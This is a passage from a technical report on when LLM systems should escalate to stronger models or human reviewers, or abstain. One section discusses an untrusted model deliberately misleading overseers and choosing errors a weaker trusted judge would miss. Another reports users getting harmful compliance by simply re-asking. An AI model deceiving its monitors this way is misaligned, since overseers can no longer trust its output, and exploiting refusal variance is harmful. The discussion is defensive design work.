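Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula that shows how a signal can detect errors well and still add little to a cascade. For two models, the gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

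a(1 - a)(A - 0.5) - b(1 - b)(B - 0.5).

Here a is the first model's accuracy and A is the signal's AUROC for predicting that model's errors, while b and B are the same quantities for the second model. A signal that predicts both models' errors equally well only identifies questions that are hard for both. In the main GSM8K test by Pishehvar and colleagues, the first term is 0.372 × 0.628 × 0.371 = 0.087 and the second is 0.484 × 0.516 × 0.139 = 0.035. The difference is 0.052, or about five percentage points. Averaging the gains they measured at different escalation rates gives almost the same figure.

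Bouchard tested the idea with simulated scores whose AUROC for predicting the current model's errors was fixed at 0.9. As the scores came to depend more on difficulty shared by all the models, the gain over random escalation at the first step fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on a broad set of exam questions. On competition mathematics, a gain of 3.9 points became a loss of 1.1.

Shared difficulty also limits how long a cascade should be. In tests with eight candidate models, five benchmarks and nine real scores, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three to five models gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points on average. Bouchard left out scores based on repeated sampling because of their cost, so these results don't measure how well a disagreement trigger would do. But the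 formula applies to any score, and repeated sampling at each step would make a long cascade even harder to justify.

### When neither model knows

The PopQA pilot by Pishehvar and colleagues is an extreme case of shared difficulty, because both models lacked most of the facts. Even if a perfect signal had escalated every error the small model made, the large model would have corrected fewer than one in five. Questions like these should go to a search tool or a database, or to a second model with access to one.

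Passing a case to a weak second model can still help. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested small and larger models from three families in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They used the gap between the probabilities of the small model's top two options, which takes only one pass through that model, to predict which errors the larger model would correct. The average AUROC was 0.705 for identifying a text's topic and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for a harder test of knowledge and reasoning.

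The larger models got only 24% to 29% of that harder test right. Escalating the best possible half of the questions would still have raised accuracy to between 33% and 36%, but using the real signal gave only 20% to 25%. The small models were often confident when wrong, so the signal was a poor guide to which questions to escalate. A better signal would have been valuable on this test, though useless on PopQA. Running both models on a few hundred labelled questions is enough to tell whether a better signal would help.

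Hossen and colleagues also found that a single threshold can favour some users. When they ranked the questions in all four languages together, the escalation rate in one language was up to 30 percentage points higher than in another. Giving each language the same quota removed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

### A stronger model or a trusted one

The second model in these experiments is stronger, meaning more accurate on the task, but its intentions aren't necessarily trusted. A stronger model is the right choice when the first model found a question hard. If overseers suspect that the first model is misleading them on purpose, they need a second model they trust, even if it is less capable than the first, because a model could do well on test questions and still mislead them when it matters. Research on AI control, which studies how to use models safely when they may be working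 against their overseers, also treats disagreement among a model's repeated proposals as a reason for scrutiny.

A weaker trusted model shouldn't simply replace the first model's answers. If the first model makes honest errors on 30% of the escalated cases and the trusted model gets 50% wrong, replacement would lower accuracy on those cases by 20 percentage points. The trusted model can be more useful as a judge of the first model's answers. Suppose 30 of 100 escalated answers are wrong, and the trusted model rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It would then pass 69 answers, of which six, or 9%, are wrong. The other 31 would need a human reviewer or a refusal. But if it rejected half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 30% of the answers that passed would be wrong, the same share as before the check.

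A model can sometimes judge work that it couldn't have produced. One that can't recall sotorasib's target can look it up in a drug reference, and one that can't write a program may be able to run tests on it. An experiment by Soiffer and colleagues suggests that a weak model can help even without such aids. They paired a translation model of 1.5 billion parameters with a much worse one of 0.5 billion, and used the worse model's translations only to decide when to escalate. This worked better than using the larger model's own token probabilities on all three translation tasks. The errors in that experiment were unintentional, though. A model that is trying to mislead could choose errors that a weaker judge is likely to miss, so a judge's record on ordinary mistakes may overstate its reliability.

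A system can have the stronger model answer the escalated question and the trusted model judge that answer. This guards against the stronger model being untrustworthy, but only in cases that the trigger escalates. To catch false answers that every sample repeats, the trusted model must also check some answers on which all the samples agree.

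## Passing the case to a human reviewer

When no available model can settle a case, the system can send it to a person. A reviewer can consult a reference, ask users what they meant or apply a policy, but takes minutes on a case that a model answers in seconds. The number of reviewers therefore limits how many cases the system can escalate to them.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a day and 5% of them are wrong. Its trigger flags 10% of the answers and catches 60% of the errors. Reviewers then get 10,000 cases, of which 3,000 are wrong and 7,000 are right. The service sends out the other 90,000 answers, of which 2,000 (2.2%) are wrong.

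If each review takes three minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, one person handles 120 cases a day and the service needs about 83 people. The table gives invented figures for the same service at four thresholds. The last column shows the error rate among the cases that each looser threshold adds to the queue.

| Share flagged | Cases for review | Errors caught | Errors sent out | Reviewers | Error rate among added cases |
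|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 17 | 50% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 42 | 33% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 83 | 20% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 3,900 | 1,100 | 167 | 9% |

A service with 42 reviewers can review only 5% of its answers, or 5,000 a day, even if the cost rule in the section on thresholds supports flagging more. If it flags 10%, the backlog grows by 5,000 cases a day. If users can wait for the day's scores, the service could instead escalate the 5,000 answers with the most disagreement each day. The cut-off would then rise on days with many hard questions, so a guarantee calibrated for a fixed threshold would no longer hold.

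Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get 20% of the 10,000 flagged cases wrong, review reduces the errors among those cases from 3,000 to 2,000, and the service's total from 5,000 to 4,000. Perfect reviewers would reduce the total to 2,000. With the same reviewers, flagging 20% of answers would be worse than flagging 10%, because only 9% of the extra cases were wrong before review and 20% would be wrong after it.

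Breast screening illustrates the trade-off between reviewers' workload and missed cases. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 1,345 mammograms, or 12.4%, for an additional human check, which led to 11 cancer diagnoses. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, the system flagged 896 mammograms and caught 10 of the 11 cancers. The looser threshold therefore required 449 more checks, or about seven hours of work at the average reading time of 59 seconds, to find one more cancer. For retinal photographs, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* recommends choosing the threshold partly by how many cases the reviewers can take.

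The amount of work left for people varies widely by task. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, ophthalmologists had to read only 7% to 17% of the images. In *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, a rule based on the model's uncertainty cut radiologists' workload by 20% at one center and 10% at another, but neither saving was statistically significant under a stricter limit on false alarms.

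Replacing one of the readers being compared can also lengthen the queue for human review. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and some centers send a case to arbitration, a joint decision by a further pair of readers, only when the first two disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google, using past mammograms from two London centers. At the center that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Total reading time there still fell by about a third, if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, as Warren and colleagues assume.

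### Why the samples disagree

A reviewer who knows why the samples disagree can do more than pick one of the answers. For example, if the model lacks the fact, as with sotorasib's target, the reviewer can check a drug reference and save the answer for the next person who asks.

The question may also have several reasonable readings. A reference can't settle which chief the user meant by "this chief", so the reviewer has to ask. If the same ambiguity keeps coming back, it is better to rewrite the instructions that the model and the reviewers follow. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) give evidence for this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They and 13 language models sorted texts from 14 political science studies into categories, all following the same written rules. On one task, clearer, longer rules raised agreement among the three people from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale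 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent models came close to that level, but two small older models did worse with the new rules. The three people had written those rules themselves, so outsiders might gain less.

The models also disagreed more on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 - p), where p is the share of models that put a text in the category. In the seven studies where people agreed most, this measure averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people gave the same answer and 0.250 on texts where they split, close to the 0.26 that a vote of 11 to 2 would score. Escalating such a text to one reviewer doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. When the task was to spot emotive rhetoric, any two of the three people agreed 53% of the time, no better than chance.

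Samples can also disagree because values conflict. For example, whether to remove an insulting political post depends on how much weight is given to free expression and to protection from harassment. The reviewer needs a written policy and the authority to apply it, and should pass cases that the policy doesn't cover to the people who write it.

Entropy doesn't distinguish between these causes, since a 6–3–1 split has an entropy of 0.90 nats whatever produced it. But the system can run two quick tests before it calls a reviewer. It can add a relevant reference passage to the prompt and sample again, since a passage containing the answer sharply lowered entropy in the experiment by Kossen and colleagues. It can also specify one reading of the question and sample again. If the samples still disagree after both tests, a conflict of values becomes a more likely explanation.

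### A signal for contested decisions

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to detect conflicts of this kind from the reasons models give. They took 1,000 social media comments from a collection that several people had rated for hate speech. GPT-5.4-Nano judged each comment five times, with instructions that emphasized in turn preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each time, it decided whether to keep or remove the comment and wrote a justification.

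Wawer and Chudziak used software to convert the justifications into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then averaged the similarity over all ten pairs. They sorted the items by whether that average reached 0.72 and whether at least four of the five decisions agreed. Human disagreement in the table ranges from 0 to 1.

| Justifications | Decisions | Items | Average human disagreement |
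|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most where the model gave similar reasons for opposite decisions. One such item complained that an unnamed group had lost touch with reality and was destroying what "we" had built. The model chose to remove it when the instructions emphasized harm and community norms, and to keep it when they emphasized free expression and the law.

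The signal identified the quarter of items on which humans disagreed most with an AUROC of 0.72. Semantic entropy over ten samples from a single set of instructions scored 0.67, and the entropy of the five votes scored 0.66. The advantage is modest, since with about 250 items in the top quarter, the margin of error on the 0.72 is about ±0.04.

The table also casts doubt on Wawer and Chudziak's recommendation to automate items where the decisions agree and the justifications are similar. People disagreed more over those items than over items where the decisions agreed but the justifications differed. The first group has only 41 items, but on these figures the second would be safer to automate.

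Ordinary repeated sampling didn't produce this signal. When all five judgments used identical instructions, the method did slightly worse than a simpler baseline that measured only how much the justifications differed. A designer who wants to find contested cases therefore has to vary the perspective, which a standard disagreement trigger doesn't do.

The target in this test was human disagreement rather than model error, so the test provides no evidence that the signal catches factual mistakes. People may disagree over an item because values conflict, context is missing or some of them are careless. A system that escalates on this signal sends people the cases they are least likely to agree on, which makes sense if the aim is to have an accountable person make contested decisions.

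### What people do with deferred cases

Studies of clinical deferral, the usual name in medicine for escalation to a person, often report only how well the model does on the cases it keeps. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of a model that abstains on a finding when the entropy of its prediction is too high. When the model kept 70% of the findings on one large dataset, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) rose by 0.07 to 0.09. Radiologists would have to judge the other 30%, and these figures don't measure how well they would do.

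The cases passed to human reviewers can include most of the disease. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. Keeping only the quarter of cases with the least uncertainty raised accuracy from 68% to 85%, mainly because the model recognized normal images better. The model still missed 39% of the abnormalities in those cases. Experts would have to review the other three quarters, which contained most of the abnormalities still to be found.

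*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people decide as well after a model defers to them as they do alone. The study gave 259 clinicians the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Everyone first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, about half of the clinicians saw all of an AI model's predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The table covers only the decisions where the model's prediction was likely to mislead.

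| Condition | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Over-reliance explains the second row, where wrong predictions led clinicians to make both kinds of error. Deferral brought unneeded treatments back to the normal level, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but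 the study was too small to test that difference.

A real trigger would probably do worse than this. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. In the invented service above, 70% of the flagged answers are correct and the trigger misses 40% of the errors. A clinician would see the missed errors as ordinary predictions, as in the second row.

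Reviewers can also reject a machine's correct answer. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 women who received a cancer diagnosis at the time or within 39 months. For 52 of them, the diagnosis came only at the next screening round. The arbitrators often had good reason to distrust the system, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known cancer location. Arbitration also raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. Designers should therefore track how often reviewers reject correct answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

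These experiments provide little evidence about fatigue. Jabbour and colleagues' survey took about 20 minutes and covered nine patients, whereas a reviewer in the invented service would see 120 cases a day, most with correct answers. Such a reviewer could plausibly start approving answers without checking them. Managers can test for this by mixing cases with known errors into the queue and comparing how many of those errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

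### Whether reviewers should see the competing answers

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs on which an AI model had deferred, half of which it had predicted correctly. Each person saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with its prediction and some with both. The table shows their accuracy, with the right-hand column calculated from the paper's reported averages.

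| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were more accurate when told that the model had deferred the case to them, perhaps because they looked harder, but less accurate when shown its prediction. When the model was wrong about a photograph, seeing only its prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points compared with seeing no message. When it was right, their accuracy rose by only 5.1 points, since most people would have agreed with the model anyway. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure of their own answer.

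Even the best result, 61.9%, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On a broader set of photographs, individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time. A designer who planned the review process around that average would badly overestimate how often people judge deferred cases correctly.

Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues showed people several competing answers to the same question, so the best policy is partly a matter of judgment. A reviewer who sees both KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D knows what to look up, and checking a reference protects them from being swayed by either answer. The people judging photographs had nothing to consult. This suggests showing the competing answers when reviewers can check them against an independent source. When reviewers have only their own judgment, the system should ask for their answer first and show the samples afterwards.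 This takes longer, so each person can handle fewer cases.

If the question is ambiguous or values conflict, reviewers should see the competing answers and the reasons for them from the start, because they need to know what the disagreement is about. I would leave out the vote counts in all these cases. A note that six of ten samples gave one answer could sway an unsure reviewer much as seeing a single prediction does.

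### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

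The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who has three minutes per case and no power to change the answer would probably not qualify.

Apart from its rule on biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a disagreement trigger could be part of a compliant system. But the trigger would not be enough alone, because overseers must be able to override the system in any situation, including when all its samples agree.

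As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I. The National Law Review gives hiring, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses, which originally had a deadline of 2 August 2026. Annex I covers AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

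*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The wildlife photograph experiment shows why design matters, since people's accuracy on equally hard cases depended on which message the system displayed.

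## Declining to answer

Refusal is right when no better judge can review the case in time and a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot should decline to answer if its samples disagree about a dose and no pharmacist is on duty. The harm depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. Sometimes refusing is more dangerous than answering. Someone whose companion is choking needs the best available instructions at once, even if the samples differ over a detail.

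### What a refusal tells the user

A user who gets a plain "I don't know" learns only to look elsewhere. This response suits the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, where the sampled dates had nothing in common.

A partial answer keeps whatever the samples share. In the sotorasib case, nine of the ten samples named a mutant form of KRAS, so the system could report that and add that the specific mutation is uncertain. The shared claim is a new answer that can also be wrong, so the system should check whether agreement on it meets the threshold too.

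Users learn from a clarifying question that they left something out. Models that answer the incomplete question instead rarely mention the gap. Sadi and colleagues collected 471 answers to questions with a missing detail, and in only 27 of them (5.7%) the model stated the interpretation it had assumed or noted that context was missing.

A list of the competing answers shows the user what to look up, which helps a pharmacist with a drug reference at hand. But the list can mislead if the right answer isn't on it. DeepSeek-V3's samples put the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" at 2 or 3, when the correct count is 1. Software that needs a single value can't use a list.

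A refusal is more useful when it includes a reason. Under the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), a model should say that it lacks current information when the answer changes over time, and that no single objective answer exists when the question is subjective. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to explain, after refusing, why it couldn't answer the question. On unanswerable questions, the model matched or beat much larger models that lacked this training.

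### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention refuses when too few samples agree, and uses labelled questions to decide how few is too few. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, tested it with Google's Gemini Pro. One version works as follows:

1. Take the model's greedy answer and draw ten more samples at temperature 0.9.
2. Ask the same model how many of the ten mean the same as the greedy answer. The score is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If it gives "8" a probability of 0.7 and "9" a probability of 0.3, the score is 8.3.
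3. On the calibration set, find the lowest threshold that satisfies the conformal rule in the section on thresholds, (k + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ α.
4. For a new question, return the greedy answer if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, refuse.

The team compared this score with the log-probability of the greedy answer on two datasets, Temporal Sequences and TriviaQA. Temporal Sequences has puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them during the day. The table shows average results with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

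| Dataset and target | Score | Refused | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 10% | Agreement | 12% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Puzzles, 10% | Log-probability | 22% | 8.4% | 11% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Agreement | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Log-probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Trivia, 10% | Agreement | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Trivia, 10% | Log-probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |

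Sample agreement worked better than log-probability on the puzzles, where some answers are a paragraph long, because long answers get lower log-probabilities even when they are right. On trivia, where answers are short, using log-probability led to fewer refusals and fewer wrong answers.

On trivia, the method met its 10% error target even though a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong, because the target is a share of all questions, including those it declined to answer.

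A simpler score counted how many samples matched the greedy answer, with the model judging each sample separately. At the 10% target, this score did slightly better on the puzzles, but on trivia it made the model refuse every question once the calibration set reached 300. Even requiring all ten samples to match must have let through too many errors, either because the model often repeated its mistakes or because it judged different answers to be similar. The weighted score avoided total refusal because it can rank questions that would all get a count of ten.

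### Why models guess

A system needs a trigger for escalation partly because models seldom decline to answer on their own. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks on which a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to select and tune models, which favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors.

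Their remedy is to put the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 - t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule in the form of exam instructions. Its weakness, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper, is that real users rarely state how sure they want the model to be.

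### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In most of the other cases, the model declines to answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort.

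The improvement did not reduce accuracy. The highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed at about that time was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1, so even the most accurate model had to guess or refuse on about a third of the questions.

A model can have a low rate without being useful. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed around September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gets half of the rest wrong, while another answers 10 correctly and gets a tenth of the rest wrong. Each declines the remaining questions. The second model gives nine wrong answers compared with the first model's 20, but it declines 81 questions.

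Disagreement between samples is a poor way to detect questions that have no answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that the signal that predicts wrong answers doesn't also identify unanswerable questions. Samples can agree if they all accept the same false premise.

Several tests now include unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. The others have answers, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist, and found that a model's behavior on these reliably predicts its behavior on real but rare concepts. More capable models are not reliably better at refusing. *PhantomBench* cites a finding from AbstentionBench that training models to reason made them worse at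 refusing, and *Abstain-R1* found no consistent advantage for stronger reasoning models.

### The cost in correct answers

The usual objection to a refusal rule is that it also blocks correct answers. Kalai and colleagues measured the effect of such a rule on both wrong and correct answers in a 2026 experiment. Each model answered a SimpleQA question just twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and refused if they weren't. The table gives the results per 100 questions, with wrong answers and refusals calculated from the paper's scores.

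| Model | Right, wrong, refused without the rule | Right, wrong, refused with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28, 1 | 61, 9, 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44, 7 | 42, 14, 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47, 4 | 36, 15, 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30, 33 | 34, 20, 46 |

The rule removed 30 errors and seven correct answers from GPT-5's results, and 19 errors and ten correct answers from Gemini's. It helped Claude least, probably because that model already left a third of the questions unanswered. With the rule, all four models would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, but higher on one where each error cancels out a correct answer.

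Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt also helped, but when that penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models still scored below zero without the two-answer rule. Each would have done better by refusing every question. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to such instructions. Until a designer has tested that, an external trigger is safer than an instruction to answer only when sure.

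How often a system should refuse depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The next table uses the invented calibration set of 500 cases from the section on thresholds, but the system now refuses instead of sending cases to a reviewer. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and an error loses either 3 or 10. The last two columns show the gain over answering everything.

| Most samples allowed outside the largest group | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost | Gain if an error loses 3 | Gain if an error loses 10 |
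|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 450 |
| 3 | 58 | 72 | 102 | 508 |
| 2 | 66 | 104 | 94 | 556 |
| 1 | 73 | 147 | 72 | 583 |
| 0 | 80 | 220 | 20 | 580 |

Each stricter limit loses more correct answers per error avoided. Lowering the limit from four to three loses 22 correct answers and avoids eight errors, while lowering it from one to zero loses 73 and avoids seven. The best limit is therefore three if an error loses 3 points and one if it loses 10. Judging whether a system refuses too often or is safe requires both the number of correct answers lost and the number of errors avoided.

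### Refusals of harmful requests

Abstention, where the system can't answer reliably, differs from a safety refusal, where it declines because the answer could help someone do harm. In the second case, a correct answer may be the most harmful. Software that groups samples by meaning can confuse the two. If six samples refuse to explain how to pick a lock and four explain it, the entropy is high even if the model can reliably explain it correctly. The system should therefore label safety refusals before it measures disagreement about facts.

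Small models' responses to the same harmful prompt often differ in whether, or how far, they comply. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled the responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label. With five samples at temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%.

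Some of these changes are matters of degree or labelling errors. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with a change fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The labelling model also sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. But the pattern across topics suggests that much of the variation is real, and responses seem to vary most where the rule is unclear. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

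If a model refuses in some samples and complies in others, a user can exploit this by asking again. Across the four models, 454 model-prompt pairs produced at least one full compliance, and the median number of attempts a user would need to get one was two. Greedy decoding reduces the variation, but it can also produce the harmful answer every time.

Larsen recommends voting among samples for high-stakes decisions. If a model complies with a harmful request in 20% of samples, a majority vote among five independent samples reduces the chance of compliance to about 6%, and answering only if all five comply reduces it to 0.03%. Under the unanimity rule, the samples would disagree and trigger escalation 67% of the time. The rule would escalate a harmless request just as often if the model wrongly refuses it in 20% of samples.

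When samples disagree about whether to answer a request that could cause serious harm, the system should escalate the request to a reviewer with a written policy or a trusted model that applies one, not to a model that merely knows more facts. It should refuse in the meantime and store the final decision, so that a repeated request isn't sampled again. For minor harms, refusing without a review may be enough.

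Larsen tested only harmful prompts, so a designer still has to measure how often samples disagree about whether to answer ordinary requests before estimating the reviewers' workload. The system also needs a separate safety filter, because a harmful request that the model answers in every sample produces no disagreement and so isn't escalated.

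## Applying the trigger to agents that act over many steps

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as a file reader or an email program, and shows it each result before it chooses its next action. One task can take dozens of these steps. If the agent has a 2% chance of making an irreparable mistake at each step, it will complete only 36% of 50-step runs without one.

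Disagreement is also harder to measure for actions than for answers. A system can't repeat a task ten times and compare the outcomes if every run sends the customer another email. Two different actions may both be right, since an agent preparing for a meeting can read the calendar first or the inbox first. And drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps means generating 500 actions instead of 50. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls repeated sampling infeasible for long tasks for this reason. The paper also tested signals that take less computation, but they were weak. On simulated customer-service tasks, token probabilities and stated confidence predicted which runs would fail with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.69.

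### What to compare

The next action is the safest to compare, because the system can sample several proposals before carrying any of them out. The hard part is deciding which proposals count as the same. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that this depends on the actions' consequences in the task, not only on what the words mean. Searching a contact list for "Alice" or "alice" returns the same result if the search ignores capitals, but a one-letter difference in an email address can send a contract to a stranger. The designer therefore has to decide, for each tool, which arguments (the values the agent passes to it, such as a recipient or a date) must match.

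Two methods from October 2026 account for more than one step. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) groups actions by two-way entailment and adds up the disagreement over later steps, giving distant steps less weight. Two runs that take the same actions in a different order would still score as disagreeing at several steps. *GraphACM* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing actions only between runs that have reached the same state. It estimates the chance that two runs in that state choose the same action. If four of five runs choose one action and the fifth chooses another, six of the ten pairs agree.

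A system can also compare plans, meaning the order in which the agent calls its tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models do 19 office-style tasks ten times each with simulated tools. Where the tool sequences were at least 90% similar on average, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Differences in the arguments passed to the tools didn't predict failure. However, the grading favored tool sequences as a predictor because it marked a run wrong for skipping a required tool, which also makes the run's sequence differ from the others. It checked only the key arguments, so many argument differences could not have counted as errors.

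The last option is to run the whole task several times and compare the results. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four agents 200 questions that required them to combine facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times. The table shows the results for three runs per question.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the majority answer | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage when all three must agree |
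|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting hardly helped, but answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models. It did almost nothing for Gemini, yet the number of different action sequences in ten runs predicted Gemini's errors with an AUROC of 0.775, the best result for any of the models. A designer should therefore test disagreement in both final answers and action sequences. Some of the signal from action sequences reflected question difficulty, but even among questions that most models found easy, agents with consistent sequences were more accurate for Gemini, Llama and GPT-5, though not for Claude.

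Yagubyan suggests saving effort by comparing only the first two tool calls, because 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in those calls. The tasks averaged only two to three calls, so differences could hardly have appeared much later. In Mehta's longer runs, agreement at the second step predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, close to chance.

Comparing whole runs is safe only if they have no outside effects. Mehta's agents searched a fixed set of documents, so one run couldn't affect the next. An agent that edits a database needs a fresh copy for each run, or earlier edits will change the task for later runs. Errors tend to vary more on longer tasks, as a later section explains, which is another reason to compare whole runs when copies are available.

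### False alarms over a whole run

If a trigger raises a false alarm on 2% of correct steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is 1 - 0.98^50, or about 64%. The trigger would therefore interrupt nearly two-thirds of the runs in which the agent makes no mistake. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

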